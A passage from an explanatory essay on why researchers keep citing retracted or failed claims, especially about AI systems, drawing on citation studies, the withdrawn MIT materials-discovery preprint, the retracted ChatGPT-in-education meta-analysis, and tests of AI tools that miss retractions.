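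About half of the articles (51.1%) had a field citation ratio above 1, meaning they received more citations than similar publications in their field. Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan call this evidence of "continued influence post-retraction", but the ratio does not separate citations made before the retraction from those made after. An article could score well above 1 even if everyone stopped citing it the day it was retracted. Articles that took longer to be retracted also tended to have more citations, as one would expect if many of the citations came before the retraction.

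Few of these articles are likely to describe failed deployments. The most common reason for retraction was compromised peer review, in which, for example, authors suggest reviewers who do not exist. Most of the articles (82%) came from special issues, which had shorter review times. A journal that retracts an article because of a fake review has not found that the AI system failed, and often there may have been no system in use.

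Only seven of the 335 notices specifically named false or manipulated data, statistical errors or unreliable results. More articles may have had such problems, since 127 notices gave only a generic list of possible concerns. The study also excluded conference papers, a major outlet for AI research. It is useful evidence about weak peer review in AI journals, but it cannot show whether authors keep citing failed systems as successes.

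### Failures that made the news

If ignorance is the main cause, authors should acknowledge a retraction more often when newspapers have covered it. They do, as studies collected by Hsiao and Schneider show:

| Retracted work | Citations examined | Share acknowledging the retraction |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers in general | 13,252 contexts | 5.4% |
| Papers by the anaesthesiologist Scott Reuben | 267 | 25.8% |
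| Two prominent Covid-19 papers from 2020 | 200 | 47.5% |
| Andrew Wakefield's paper linking a vaccine to autism, 2011–2018 | 502 | 71.7% |

But even for Wakefield's paper, probably the most notorious retraction in medicine, 142 of the 502 citations did not mention that it had been retracted. Some authors who left this out may still have criticised the paper. Some articles citing the Covid-19 papers may already have been in press when the journals retracted those papers.

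These excuses are less convincing for authors who cite Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist who fabricated data and had 58 papers retracted. The case drew heavy media coverage and helped change how psychologists do research. Yet other authors cited Stapel's 20 most cited papers 102 times after their retraction, and 78.4% of those citations were positive, according to Schneider and colleagues.

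AI failures can be just as public. MIT publicly disowned a preprint on AI and scientific discovery in 2025, and the press covered both Watson for Oncology's unsafe recommendations and its end. Tiwari and colleagues may have missed this coverage when they listed the program as still in use. No journal had issued a notice about the product that could have reached them through PubMed or Zotero, so a better system for distributing retraction notices would not have helped. But they could have found the news by searching the web for the product's name.

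## The view that authors cite without checking

On this view, most authors miss warnings about a paper because they don't look for them. They pick the paper because it is on topic and appeared in a good journal, perhaps after seeing it in someone else's reference list, and never find out what happened to the paper or the system afterwards. These authors are also unaware of the failure, but they could easily have learned of it.

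Citing a paper without checking it is often reasonable. At ten minutes each, checking the 230 or so works that Tiwari and colleagues cite would take about 38 hours, and most checks would find that the paper's claims still hold. Peer reviewers have read the papers and other scientists rely on them, so an author who trusts both will usually be right. But when everyone relies on others to check, few people are left to notice a claim that has failed.

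*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) offers some evidence that authors overlook warnings that are easy to find. The researchers randomly sampled 400 papers that journals had retracted at least two years earlier, and found 397 of them in OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly work. OpenAlex labels 392 of these as retracted, yet 212 of the 397 (53%) were cited at least once a year or more after retraction. The median number of these late citations was one, and a single paper received 637 of the 2,210. Some of the labels may have been added after the citations, and some of the citations may warn readers about the retracted paper. The researchers tried to find out how the citing authors used the papers, but their method failed its accuracy test.

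### Citations from distant fields

Authors are probably most tempted to take shortcuts in subjects they know little about. Woo and Walsh (2024), in *On the shoulders of fallen giants*, tested this with 2,123 retracted papers and 103,245 pairs of a retracted paper and an article citing it. They excluded self-citations and retracted papers with fewer than ten citations. About 38% of the citations came after the year of the retraction. The average share per paper was higher, at 44.5%, because heavily cited papers had proportionally fewer late citations.

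To measure how far apart two papers' fields were, Woo and Walsh ran each title and abstract through SPECTER, a language model that turns a scientific text into a list of 768 numbers. Papers on similar subjects get similar lists. One can picture each list as an arrow, so that the distance between two papers depends on the angle between their arrows:

distance = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a and b are the two lists, and the fraction is the cosine of the angle between them. The distance is 0 when the arrows point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The average distance in the sample was 0.29. The distance compares the texts and doesn't measure what the authors know, so a sociologist with a physics degree would still count as unfamiliar with physics.

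Citations from more distant fields were more likely to come after the retraction. Each increase in distance of one standard deviation (0.11) raised that likelihood by about 1.1 percentage points. Later citations would tend to come from more distant fields even without retractions, because ideas take time to spread, so Woo and Walsh controlled for each paper's age when it was cited. They could separate the effect of age from that of retraction because journals retract some papers within two years and others much later.

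This result could reflect either shortcuts or ignorance of the retraction, since outsiders are less likely to hear about one however carefully they read. Woo and Walsh therefore compared journals, because retractions from famous ones such as *Nature* and *Science* get more publicity. If authors read carefully and worry about critics catching their mistakes, distance should matter less for papers in famous journals, but if they take shortcuts, it should matter more, because they will treat a famous name as proof of quality in a subject they can't judge.

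Distance did matter more. For papers from ordinary journals, one standard deviation raised the chance of a late citation by about 0.8 percentage points. For papers from journals with an impact factor above about 18, which marks the top quarter of the sample, the increase was about 1.9 points. (A journal's impact factor is a measure of how often authors cite its recent papers.)

The pattern is consistent with authors taking shortcuts, but it could also arise if specialists hear quickly about a retraction in *Nature* and stop citing the paper, while outsiders don't hear about it and keep citing it. Distance would then matter more for famous journals even if every author read carefully. Woo and Walsh mention earlier findings that citations to highly visible papers fall more sharply after retraction, and specialists may account for most of that fall.

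The effects are also small, and the difference between journals is somewhat fragile. It was not statistically significant when Woo and Walsh measured distance by counting shared words instead of using SPECTER. It was significant for papers retracted because of severe misconduct, such as fabricated data, but not for other retracted papers. Woo and Walsh suggest that the difference is less clear for these other papers because authors sometimes cite them on purpose, thinking some of the findings are still valid.

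Woo and Walsh also looked at the wording of 4,777 late citations. Only 83 (1.74%) included the word "retract", "retracted" or "retraction". That is lower than Hsiao and Schneider's 5.4%, probably in part because Woo and Walsh searched for fewer terms. The share of citations that named only the retracted paper fell from 59.3% before the retraction to 52.1% afterwards. The rest were in groups, where an author supports a sentence with several references and may have read none of them closely. However, authors may well cite any paper in groups more often as it ages.

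Researchers routinely cite claims about AI deployments from outside their own field. Oncologists cite computer scientists, and economists and policy researchers cite both. If people check sources less carefully outside their field, these researchers are the most likely to repeat a claim that specialists have already abandoned, although nobody has measured this for AI.

### Copied misprints

Simkin and Roychowdhury, two engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, found a way to estimate how many references authors copy from each other. In *Read before you cite!*, they report that many misprints in citations are identical. Two authors who each mistype a four-digit page number are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance, so if dozens of authors give the same wrong page, most of them must have copied it.

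Their main example, which *Theory of citing* (2011) works through again, is a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless. It had 4,301 citations by late 2002, of which 196 contained a misprint in the volume, page number or year. There were only 45 different misprints, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

The simplest estimate assumes that the 45 authors who each introduced a new misprint had looked at the original paper, and that the other 151 copied. The share of "readers" among these authors is then:

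45 / 196 ≈ 0.23

But someone can also introduce a new misprint while copying. Simkin and Roychowdhury therefore tried a different argument, based on how far a misprint spreads. Each misprint was copied 151 / 45 ≈ 3.4 times on average, counting copies of copies. A correct reference should spread in the same way, so for every author who consulted the original there should be about 3.4 who copied, and the share of readers is 1 / (1 + 3.4), which again comes to 0.23. A last correction allows for people who miscopy a reference and so create a new misprint:

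(45 / 196) × (4,301 − 196) / (4,301 − 45) ≈ 0.22

For the 12 physics papers they studied, this formula gives shares from 11% to 58%. In simulations that assumed the same true share for all 12, the best estimate was 18%, with a 95% probability that the true share was below 34%. They conclude that authors copy about 70–90% of citations from other reference lists.

Critics objected that some misprints are more likely than others, so different authors could make the same one by accident. Simkin and Roychowdhury reply that a typical reference has more than fifty likely misprints. Even a misprint with a 1 in 50 chance would be expected about 4 times among the 196, but one appeared 78 times. A more damaging problem is that authors repeat their own misprints in later papers. Allowing for this raises the estimate for the Kosterlitz and Thouless paper from 23% to about 29%. The citation database also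 introduced errors. When the researchers checked 88 supposed misprints against the original articles, 16 of the citations were correct.

The most serious objection is that copying a reference doesn't prove that the author never read the paper. Someone may read a paper closely and then copy the reference from a colleague's list to save typing. Simkin and Roychowdhury concede that non-reading "cannot be rigorously proved", but they think people rarely read a paper and then copy its reference from a list. Before the internet, copying a reference from a list took about as much effort as copying it from the paper itself, and anyone who used a misprinted reference to find the paper would probably have noticed the mistake.

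Their definition of a reader is also generous in one respect, because it includes anyone who took the reference from the original or from a trusted database, even without reading a page. In an earlier survey that Woo and Walsh cite, authors said they had thoroughly read about 75% of the works they cited, but few people like to admit citing work they haven't read. The true share of cited works that authors read may lie well above 20% and below 75%.

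The 12 papers are also unusually celebrated. Physicists can learn what such papers contain from textbooks and lectures, so they have less need to open them. Simkin and Roychowdhury's model implies that a larger share of the people who cite an obscure paper have read it. If a paper has only ten citations, about four of the ten people citing it would have consulted it.

However, reading a paper does less to prevent citing failed claims than it seems. A fraudulent trial can look sound to someone who reads every word, and a 2017 study of Watson for Oncology contains nothing about IBM's later decision to drop the product. Checking the journal's current page or searching for the product would have helped. Authors who copy a reference don't check the journal's page, whether or not they once read the paper, so the misprints are better evidence that authors miss retraction notices than that they cite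 papers they haven't read.

### How a claim gains authority

A copied reference does more damage when the claim attached to it also changes. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) followed a single medical claim through 242 papers. Many researchers believed that in patients with inclusion body myositis, a disease that weakens muscles, the muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, and that this protein, known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, damages the fibres. Greenberg collected every statement about this claim in the English-language papers indexed in PubMed, and the 675 citations that supported or disputed it.

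He found three kinds of distortion. One was bias, the neglect of evidence against the claim. Of the ten papers with original data on the question, four supported the claim and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten. In three of the neglected studies, independent laboratories had examined 35 patients and found no affected fibres in 28 of them. Personal rivalry doesn't seem to explain the neglect, because the laboratory that produced the four popular papers had also produced two of the ignored ones. One of those two was never cited again by the laboratory's own members.

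Another was amplification, where a claim spreads through papers that contain no data on it. Greenberg counted citation paths, chains of citations that link one paper to another. From 1996 to 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, while supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. Of all the paths, 63% ran through one review article, and 95% through four reviews by the same research group.

Counting paths exaggerates the growth. If ten articles cite a review and the review cites four original studies, those 14 citations form 40 paths from an article to a study. Paths are useful for finding the papers that everyone depends on, but not for counting how many people believe something.

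Greenberg called the remaining distortion invention. Some authors had hypothesized that the protein builds up before other damage appears, and later authors cited their papers for this as a fact. Of 37 citations supporting the idea, nine led to papers that didn't discuss the timing. Authors also reversed findings. In one study, researchers found none of the protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, but authors cited the study in three later papers as confirming the claim.

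The same distortions could carry an AI claim from a pilot study to a textbook. This example uses Fernmark, an imaginary program that flags likely strokes on brain scans.

| Publication | Wording | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot report from one hospital, 60 patients | "Doctors read flagged scans 11 minutes sooner, which might reduce disability." | The doctors measured reading times, not disability |
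| Report from a second hospital | "Fernmark made no difference to reading times." | Later authors ignore it (bias) |
| Review article | "Fernmark speeds up stroke care and is likely to reduce disability." | The reviewer cites only the pilot, and "might" becomes "is likely to" (bias and invention) |
| Ten later articles | "Fernmark is likely to reduce disability." | All ten cite the review and add no data (amplification) |
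| Textbook | "AI reduces disability after a stroke." | A guess about one product becomes a fact about AI (invention) |

If the textbook's author cites the review and three of the ten articles, students will see four sources for a claim that nobody has tested. Looking for retractions won't help them, because there are none. They would have to trace the claim back to the pilot, notice that it contains no figures on disability, and ask whether the hospital still uses Fernmark. Real authors do much the same as the textbook's author, as Tiwari and colleagues did when they credited Watson for Oncology with better treatment recommendations.

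Greenberg's study doesn't settle whether the authors he followed were careless. He writes that many of them may not have known about the critical data, since no review mentioned it. Joining a popular view also makes it easier to publish and win grants, and he found bias or invention in eight of nine funded grant proposals. He did most of the sorting himself, though a colleague checked 17% of the papers, and he did no experiments to test the claim. To show how much the bias mattered, he simulated a network in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the critical evidence available at the time. In that simulation, five of the six neglected papers became as authoritative as the popular ones.

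Other researchers have found similar patterns elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a network of 72 studies on surgery to remove cancer that has spread to the lungs. Authors who believed in the operation cited each other heavily, while an article questioning whether it worked received two citations. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects of bisphenol* reports that papers finding harm from bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, were 1.5 times more likely to attract a citation than papers that did not. Citation bias can therefore favour alarming results as well as good news.

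### AI tools and retracted papers

Authors increasingly use software to find and summarise papers. If the software doesn't check whether a paper is still valid, an author who relies on it unintentionally cites the paper without checking it.

In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT 4o-mini, a small model, the title and abstract of each of 217 papers that had attracted wide attention online, and asked it 30 times to assess the quality of the research. Journals had retracted most of the papers, and the others had corrections or public doubts about their reliability. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 of the papers received fairly high scores. The researchers also asked ten times whether each of 61 claims from retracted papers was true, and about two-thirds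 of the answers were yes or at least positive.

The quality test was indirect because nobody asked the model whether the papers had been retracted. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, put that question to three models that anyone can download and run offline. He used 161 of the earlier papers, all retracted before October 2023, so that news of the retractions had time to reach the training data. In 82% of cases, OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B wrongly answered that the paper had not been retracted. The figure was 84% for Google's Gemma 3 27B and 88% for DeepSeek R1.

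The models had a little information about which papers had been retracted. All three identified the same 14 retractions, while fewer than one such match would be expected by chance. They also rarely flagged sound papers, with 55 false alarms in about 49,000 answers based on full texts. But when they did identify a retraction, they often explained it incorrectly, and many of their wrong answers stated only that the title and abstract contained no sign of a retraction.

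One reason may be the text that models are trained on. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* reports a search for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a large collection of research papers for training language models. The collection contained about a third of them, including nearly half of the retracted papers in health and biology. For 79% of a checked sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. A model trained only on peS2o would have no information about those retractions, though most models are also trained on other sources.

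Looking papers up online should help, and Thelwall notes that the web versions of these models can do so. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools, including three designed for research, between June and September 2025. They chose the ten most cited retracted papers and five that had been retracted very recently. For each paper, they requested an overview of its topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and asked whether it had been retracted and why.

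| Tool | Papers with all five answers correct (of 15) | Papers that appeared in overviews or lists without a warning (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus (research tool) | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS (research tool) | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace (research tool) | 0 | 8 |

The scoring was strict. One wrong answer out of five spoiled a paper's result, and the researchers marked an answer as wrong if it called a retracted paper "controversial" without saying a journal had retracted it. A low number in the last column isn't necessarily good, because the tool may have failed to find the paper. Even so, the three tools sold to researchers did worse than the general chatbots, which is the opposite of what a buyer would expect. When the researchers repeated each question, the rating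 changed for about 3% of questions with ChatGPT 4 and 25% with Consensus.

These tests covered free versions that are now more than a year old, and Thelwall's 2026 retest did not include web search, so they are weak evidence about the best tools of late 2026. They do show that an author who used a popular free assistant in the summer of 2025 had a fair chance of getting a retracted paper without a warning.

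*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score for AI systems that carry out research on their own:

score = 1 − (retracted papers used as support without a warning) / (all citations used as support)

A system that supports its claims with 40 citations, two of them to retracted papers with no warning of the retraction, would score 0.95. Citing a retracted paper as history or as a warning would not lower the score. Retracted papers are rare, so almost any system would score close to 1 on ordinary questions, and the test is informative only on subjects with many retractions. Calculating the same score for failed deployments would require a list of them, and no such list exists.

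### Invented references

Language models also produce references to papers that don't exist, which is a different problem from citing a real paper whose claim has failed. A reader can expose an invented reference by trying to find the paper. A study of Watson for Oncology is easy to find, with the right authors, title and journal, so software that only checks whether references exist would not flag any citation to it.

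Invented references bear on whether authors check their sources, because an author who opened every source would catch them. They seem to be rare in published work. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) examined 50 preprint surveys of research on language models, posted between September 2025 and January 2026. Of the 9,012 scholarly references he could check, 13 (0.14%) were invented, and 11 of those were in two surveys. İlter made the final judgments himself with help from an AI assistant, and nobody repeated them independently.

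Nine of the 13 references mixed pieces of real publications. One gave the correct preprint identifier for a real paper on a method called Self-Refine, but its author names were invented and its title had "with GPT-4" added. The objection to Simkin and Roychowdhury applies here too, since the people who wrote the survey may have read the real paper and let software garble the reference.

*HalluCitation Matters* (2026) covers far more papers, 17,842 from three leading conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025. The researchers extracted the references from PDFs, compared the titles with databases, and searched by hand for any that had no match. They report 300 affected papers, or about 1.7%. That is a share of papers, while İlter's 0.14% is a share of references, so the two aren't comparable. By paper, İlter's figure is 8% (4 of 50), but surveys have very long reference lists, and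 50 is a small sample.

These rates do not measure how many authors skip checking, because most unchecked references are real and the failure to check them goes undetected. They also do not measure how often authors cite failed systems, because removing every invented reference would still leave the citations to discredited trials in place.

İlter's own study also shows how easily a failed claim can stay in circulation. In January 2026, the first version of his preprint put the share of untraceable references at 17%. A reader's question led him to re-examine the figure, and he found that his software had misread the PDFs. It had often joined a paper's identifier to the web address printed after it, then reported the result as an untraceable reference. None of the 939 references it had flagged turned out to be invented. İlter disowned the figure in November and explained the errors in detail,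 but a PDF saved in January still gives the 17% figure without a warning.

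## The view that good news is rewarded

On this view, so few authors check their sources because those who find that a claim has failed lose a point that helped their argument. Success stories about AI are useful to almost everyone who passes them on. Researchers win publications and press coverage, journals gain readers, companies get free advertising, and officials get support for policies they may already favour. Some of these people also produce the evidence, as IBM's staff and customers did in nearly all the early studies of Watson for Oncology.

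Correcting a claim usually brings a researcher much less reward than publishing a new one. In *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, Ankel-Peters and Fiala looked at replications that the American Economic Review, a leading journal, published between 2010 and 2020 as comments on earlier papers, and found that other authors barely cited them. A researcher who needs citations to win a job or a grant would therefore do better to write a new paper than to correct an old one.

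The best AI examples for this view are two recent papers on the benefits of AI that received enormous attention before critics discredited them.

### A 44% rise in discoveries

In late 2024, an MIT economics doctoral student seemed to have unusually good evidence that AI speeds up science. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) described a large US firm that gave 1,018 of its scientists an AI tool for discovering materials, in random order. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials, which led to 39% more patent filings and a 17% rise in product innovation.

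The Wall Street Journal ran a photograph of Aidan Toner-Rodgers beside two of MIT's best-known economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor. Acemoglu, who had just won a Nobel prize, called Toner-Rodgers's preprint "fantastic", and Autor said he was "floored". These details come from *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a post on the blog The BS Detector by a writer trained in materials science. The Atlantic and Nature also covered the preprint. According to Toner-Rodgers's website, the Quarterly Journal of Economics, the top journal in the field, had invited him to revise and resubmit it.

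Official bodies used it too. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* names a Congressional Research Service report of March 27, 2025 and a European Central Bank publication of April 1, 2025.

By then, Acemoglu and Autor had grown concerned about the research and reported it to MIT, which began a confidential review in early February. The public heard nothing until May 16, when MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Acemoglu and Autor added that nobody should rely on the findings in academic or public discussions. MIT had told Toner-Rodgers, who was no longer a student there, to ask the preprint archive arXiv to withdraw the paper, but he had not, so MIT made the request itself. arXiv's administrators marked the preprint as withdrawn on May 20 and replaced it with a version that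 has no PDF.

MIT did not explain what was wrong with the data, citing student privacy laws. The BS Detector's writer argues that Toner-Rodgers probably made it all up:

- Very few US companies employ a thousand people to discover materials, and hardly any divide them fairly evenly among fields as different as biomaterials and metal alloys.
- A company that had run such an expensive trial would be unlikely to hand the data to a first-year student instead of publishing the results itself.
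- Almost every measure showed a clear and statistically significant effect, which is rare in a study of something so complicated.
- Toner-Rodgers claimed to have compared the crystal structures of new and old materials, a task that is hard even for specialists. The resulting graph looked strikingly like one from a paper on drug development that he cited.

Corning, a glass and materials company, had also complained in January 2025 that Toner-Rodgers had registered the web address corningresearch.com. None of this proves fabrication, but together with MIT's statement it leaves no reason to believe the 44% figure.

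So far, the case fits the view well. A student gained fame from a striking result, which reached a central bank before the public heard of any problem. But the blogger gives a different reason for not noticing the problem himself. He had seen the press coverage but never opened the preprint, because it seemed unsurprising that AI tools would make researchers more productive. He gained nothing from the claim and overlooked the problem because the claim was plausible.

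Readers can still come across the claim without a warning. RePEc, a free index of economics papers, listed Toner-Rodgers's full abstract in January 2026, eight months after the withdrawal. The entry had no withdrawal notice and described the preprint as "revised May 2025", which made the withdrawal look like an update. A link to the archive was labelled "Latest version". As of August 2026, The Decoder's *AI-supported research discovers 44% more new materials than conventional teams* had no correction either.

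Authors who cite the preprint as evidence after its withdrawal are harder to find. RePEc lists only two papers that cite it, from 2024 and January 2025, and neither author team could have known it would be withdrawn. RePEc's list is far from complete, so later citations may well exist, but no clear example has been found.

### ChatGPT in the classroom

Wang and Fan, in *The effect of ChatGPT on students’ learning performance*, did a meta-analysis of 51 studies of students who used ChatGPT. It appeared in May 2025 in Humanities & Social Sciences Communications, a Springer Nature journal. The main result was a "large positive" effect on learning performance, with g = 0.867. This number compares the two groups of students:

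g = (average score with ChatGPT − average score without) / standard deviation of the scores

On an exam where the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of 0.867 means that students with ChatGPT score almost 9 points higher on average. Wang and Fan also reported moderate effects of about 0.46 on students' perception of learning and on higher-order thinking. They suggested that governments adopt policies promoting ChatGPT in universities and secondary schools, according to GovTech's *Science Journal Retracts Oft-Cited Paper on Positive Impact of ChatGPT* (2026).

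Ben Williamson, who studies digital education at the University of Edinburgh, recalled in 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* (2026) that readers had accessed the paper almost 400,000 times within a month. He said that influential people had shared it as a reason to promote AI in education. Forbes put it on a list of AI papers that everyone should read. Education technology companies used it to advertise their products, according to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted*. This advertising is the most direct evidence in either case that people with something to sell helped spread a claim.

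Within a month, Williamson published a blog post calling the study flawed and overhyped. Ilkka Tuomi, a Finnish researcher, objected that Wang and Fan had not assessed the quality of the 51 studies, some of which came from low-quality and possibly predatory journals. He also noticed that their search terms matched those of an earlier meta-analysis, including its spelling mistakes. Both critics doubted that researchers could have completed dozens of good studies within two and a half years of ChatGPT's release. A classroom experiment may last only four weeks, so the speed doesn't prove the studies were bad, but it makes the lack of a quality check more serious.

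The most detailed criticism came from Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic of the Arctic University of Norway. In *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)*, a preprint posted in summer 2025, they reported numerous mistakes in how Wang and Fan copied data from the original studies. They corresponded with Wang and Fan for two weeks without getting anything fixed, then called on the journal to consider a retraction. Plagiarism Today adds that one of the pooled studies had itself been retracted, and that Wang and Fan's own chart of the results indicated an effect nearer 0.5 than 0.867.

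Even 0.5 may be far too high, and the reason shows how a preference for good news can distort a meta-analysis. In 33 of the 51 studies, fewer than 35 students used ChatGPT. If each group has 35 students, the standard error of g is roughly:

√(1/35 + 1/35) ≈ 0.24

A result usually counts as statistically significant only if it is at least about twice its standard error, which here means a g of about 0.48. If ChatGPT had no effect and journals published only significant results in its favour, every published study of this size would still report a g of at least 0.48, and even a careful meta-analysis would find a substantial benefit. Nobody has shown that this happened with the 51 studies, but pooling many small studies would not correct for it.

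The journal retracted the paper on April 22, 2026, almost a year after publication and at least nine months after Ingebrigtsen and Lukic asked it to act, well over the 25 weeks that the US National Academies now recommend. In the retraction notice, the editor cites "discrepancies in the meta-analysis" that undermine confidence in its validity, and records that Wang and Fan did not respond to correspondence about the retraction. The notice does not list the discrepancies, so readers who want to know what went wrong have to find the critics' work. Springer Nature confirmed that the retraction was largely due to Ingebrigtsen and Lukic, according to Plagiarism Today.

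News reports give different citation counts for the paper. Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* (2026) gives Springer Nature's figures as 262 citations in the publisher's own peer-reviewed journals and more than 500 overall. The smaller figure may instead come from a database that covers fewer publications. It would be surprising if one publisher's journals supplied about half of all the citations, and GovTech found a similar figure, 270, on nature.com.

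Neither total separates citations made before the retraction from later ones, or shows how the citing papers used the paper. Williamson's research centre at the University of Edinburgh describes it as "copiously cited" in support of chatbots in education, but gives no count (*Ben Williamson reflects on Springer Nature retracted paper on ChatGPT in education*, 2026). Some papers published after the retraction probably cite it because their authors had already finished writing.

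Others may not have heard about the retraction. In Riedman Report's *Retracted study claimed ChatGPT helps students learn* (2026), a writer who follows AI in education "very closely" admits to missing the news for a week. In May 2026, an entry in a University of Regensburg database still described the paper as showing that ChatGPT improves learning.

### Do exciting findings hold up less often?

If journals and readers reward exciting claims, the most cited findings might also be the least reliable. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) tested this in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, using 80 experimental papers from psychology, economics and general science. The study did not involve AI systems. The papers came from three large projects in which other researchers had repeated the experiments. A finding counted as replicated if the new experiment produced a statistically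 significant effect in the same direction, and by that standard half of the 80 failed to replicate.

| Source of the papers | Papers | Failed to replicate | Later citations that acknowledge the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology journals | 41 | 25 | 12% |
| Economics journals | 18 | 7 | 9% |
| *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 8 | 15% |

By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations each than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year. The gap hardly changed after the failures became public. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy read a sample of about 2,000 later citations to the failed papers, and only 12% mentioned the failure or any conflicting evidence. That is higher than the 5.4% that Hsiao and Schneider found for retractions.

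Before the experiments were repeated, experts bet in prediction markets on which findings would replicate, and their bets predicted the results well. The papers they considered least likely to replicate had more citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers and editors often have similar doubts but apply lower standards when a result is interesting.

A journal can value interest and reliability equally and still publish exciting papers that are less reliable than its dull ones. Suppose nine papers each score 1, 2 or 3 for interest and 1, 2 or 3 for reliability, with every combination appearing once, so that the two qualities are unrelated. The journal accepts the six papers whose scores add up to at least 4. The only accepted paper with an interest score of 1 has a reliability score of 3. The two with an interest score of 2 average 2.5 for reliability, and the three with an interest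 score of 3 average 2.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy acknowledge that they cannot test this explanation, because they have no data on papers journals rejected and their results are only correlations. The sample is also small, and a few very popular papers can shift an average a lot. They tried dozens of statistical models to check that the gap did not depend on their modeling choices. But in the psychology project alone, the gap was small and not statistically significant.

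Other evidence is mixed. In cancer biology, *Visualization toolkits for enriching meta-analyses* reports that fully replicated studies attracted more online attention and more citations in policy documents than studies that failed to replicate, which is the opposite of what the view predicts. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) also estimates that citations to psychology papers fall by 14% on average after a failed replication.

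The Wire Science made the finding itself sound more exciting by reporting that papers that failed to replicate had been cited "153-times more" than the others. The actual difference was 153 citations.

For AI, the study partly supports the view. Journals and readers may favour striking claims over solid ones, but the study doesn't show that they favour good news. A surprising report that an AI system harmed patients could be as interesting as a report that it saved them, and might attract as many citations.

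### Writing that assumes AI works

Critics of AI can also have reasons to repeat claims of success. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that scholars and policymakers, including many who warn about AI, assume that deployed systems do what their makers promise. The paper calls this the functionality assumption. It borrows the term "criti-hype" from the historian Lee Vinsel for criticism that depends on exaggerated claims about the technology. For example, a warning that an AI tool will manipulate voters depends on the tool being good at manipulating people.

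Raji and colleagues find the assumption that AI works in several kinds of writing. They cite a review of AI ethics guidelines in which few of the documents acknowledged that AI might not work as advertised. The guidelines on trust mostly discussed how to make people trust AI, not how to make it reliable. Auditors of hiring software typically check whether it selects enough applicants from protected groups, but rarely whether its scores predict who will do the job well, so a tool that picked applicants at random could pass.

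To show that the assumption is often wrong, Raji and colleagues collected 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology reportedly caused harm. They sorted the causes into four groups: tasks that no system could do, engineering mistakes, failures that appear only after deployment, and false or exaggerated claims about what a product can do. Michigan's MIDAS algorithm wrongly accused people of unemployment fraud in more than 20,000 cases. New York's transport authority went ahead with a facial recognition programme even though a pilot had a reported error rate of 100%.

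The 283 cases can't show how often AI fails, because Raji and colleagues chose them from a database of incidents and controversies and kept only the failures. They also dismissed fears of losing control of AI as extremely premature, partly because systems at the time so often failed at simple tasks. That reason is weaker now that AI is far more capable. But a product built on a powerful model can still fail in a particular hospital or school, so their advice to ask whether a system works is as relevant as before.

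The official *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reproduces Raji and colleagues' list of failure types and warns that misleading advertising could become a substantial source of risk.

The functionality assumption helps explain why Toner-Rodgers's preprint appealed to so many people. Optimists could cite the 44% increase in discoveries. Writers worried about inequality could cite the finding that the best scientists nearly doubled their output while the bottom third gained little, and those worried about working life could cite the finding that 82% of the scientists were less satisfied with their jobs. All of these arguments assumed that the tool worked. "Good news" is therefore too narrow a name for what people reward, since a claim that AI is powerful can also be useful to people who dislike it.

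### Rewards before and after a correction

The attention a paper gets before it is corrected is not evidence that rewards lead people to cite it afterwards. The Congressional Research Service and the European Central Bank used the preprint in documents published while MIT was keeping its concerns confidential. They may have wanted evidence about AI and productivity, but nothing suggests that they would have used the preprint after May 2025. Similarly, most of the ChatGPT paper's readers came in the first month, before there was a retraction notice.

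According to *Self-correction in science*, a retraction cuts a paper's citations by more than half in the following years. This fall is compatible both with honest authors learning that the claim is wrong and with self-interest. If authors cared only about having a convenient claim, the fall might be smaller, because the claim would support their argument just as well as before. But a reviewer or critic may notice the retraction, so authors who weigh the claim's benefit against the risk of embarrassment would also cite the paper less.

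A better test would compare authors who know about a retraction but have different amounts to gain from the retracted claim. Researchers could email everyone who had cited Wang and Fan to tell them about the retraction, then follow what they published next. If ignorance is the main problem, employees of education technology firms and academics with no commercial ties should both stop using the paper as proof. If rewards matter, the employees should be more likely to keep using it. No such comparison seems to exist for AI.

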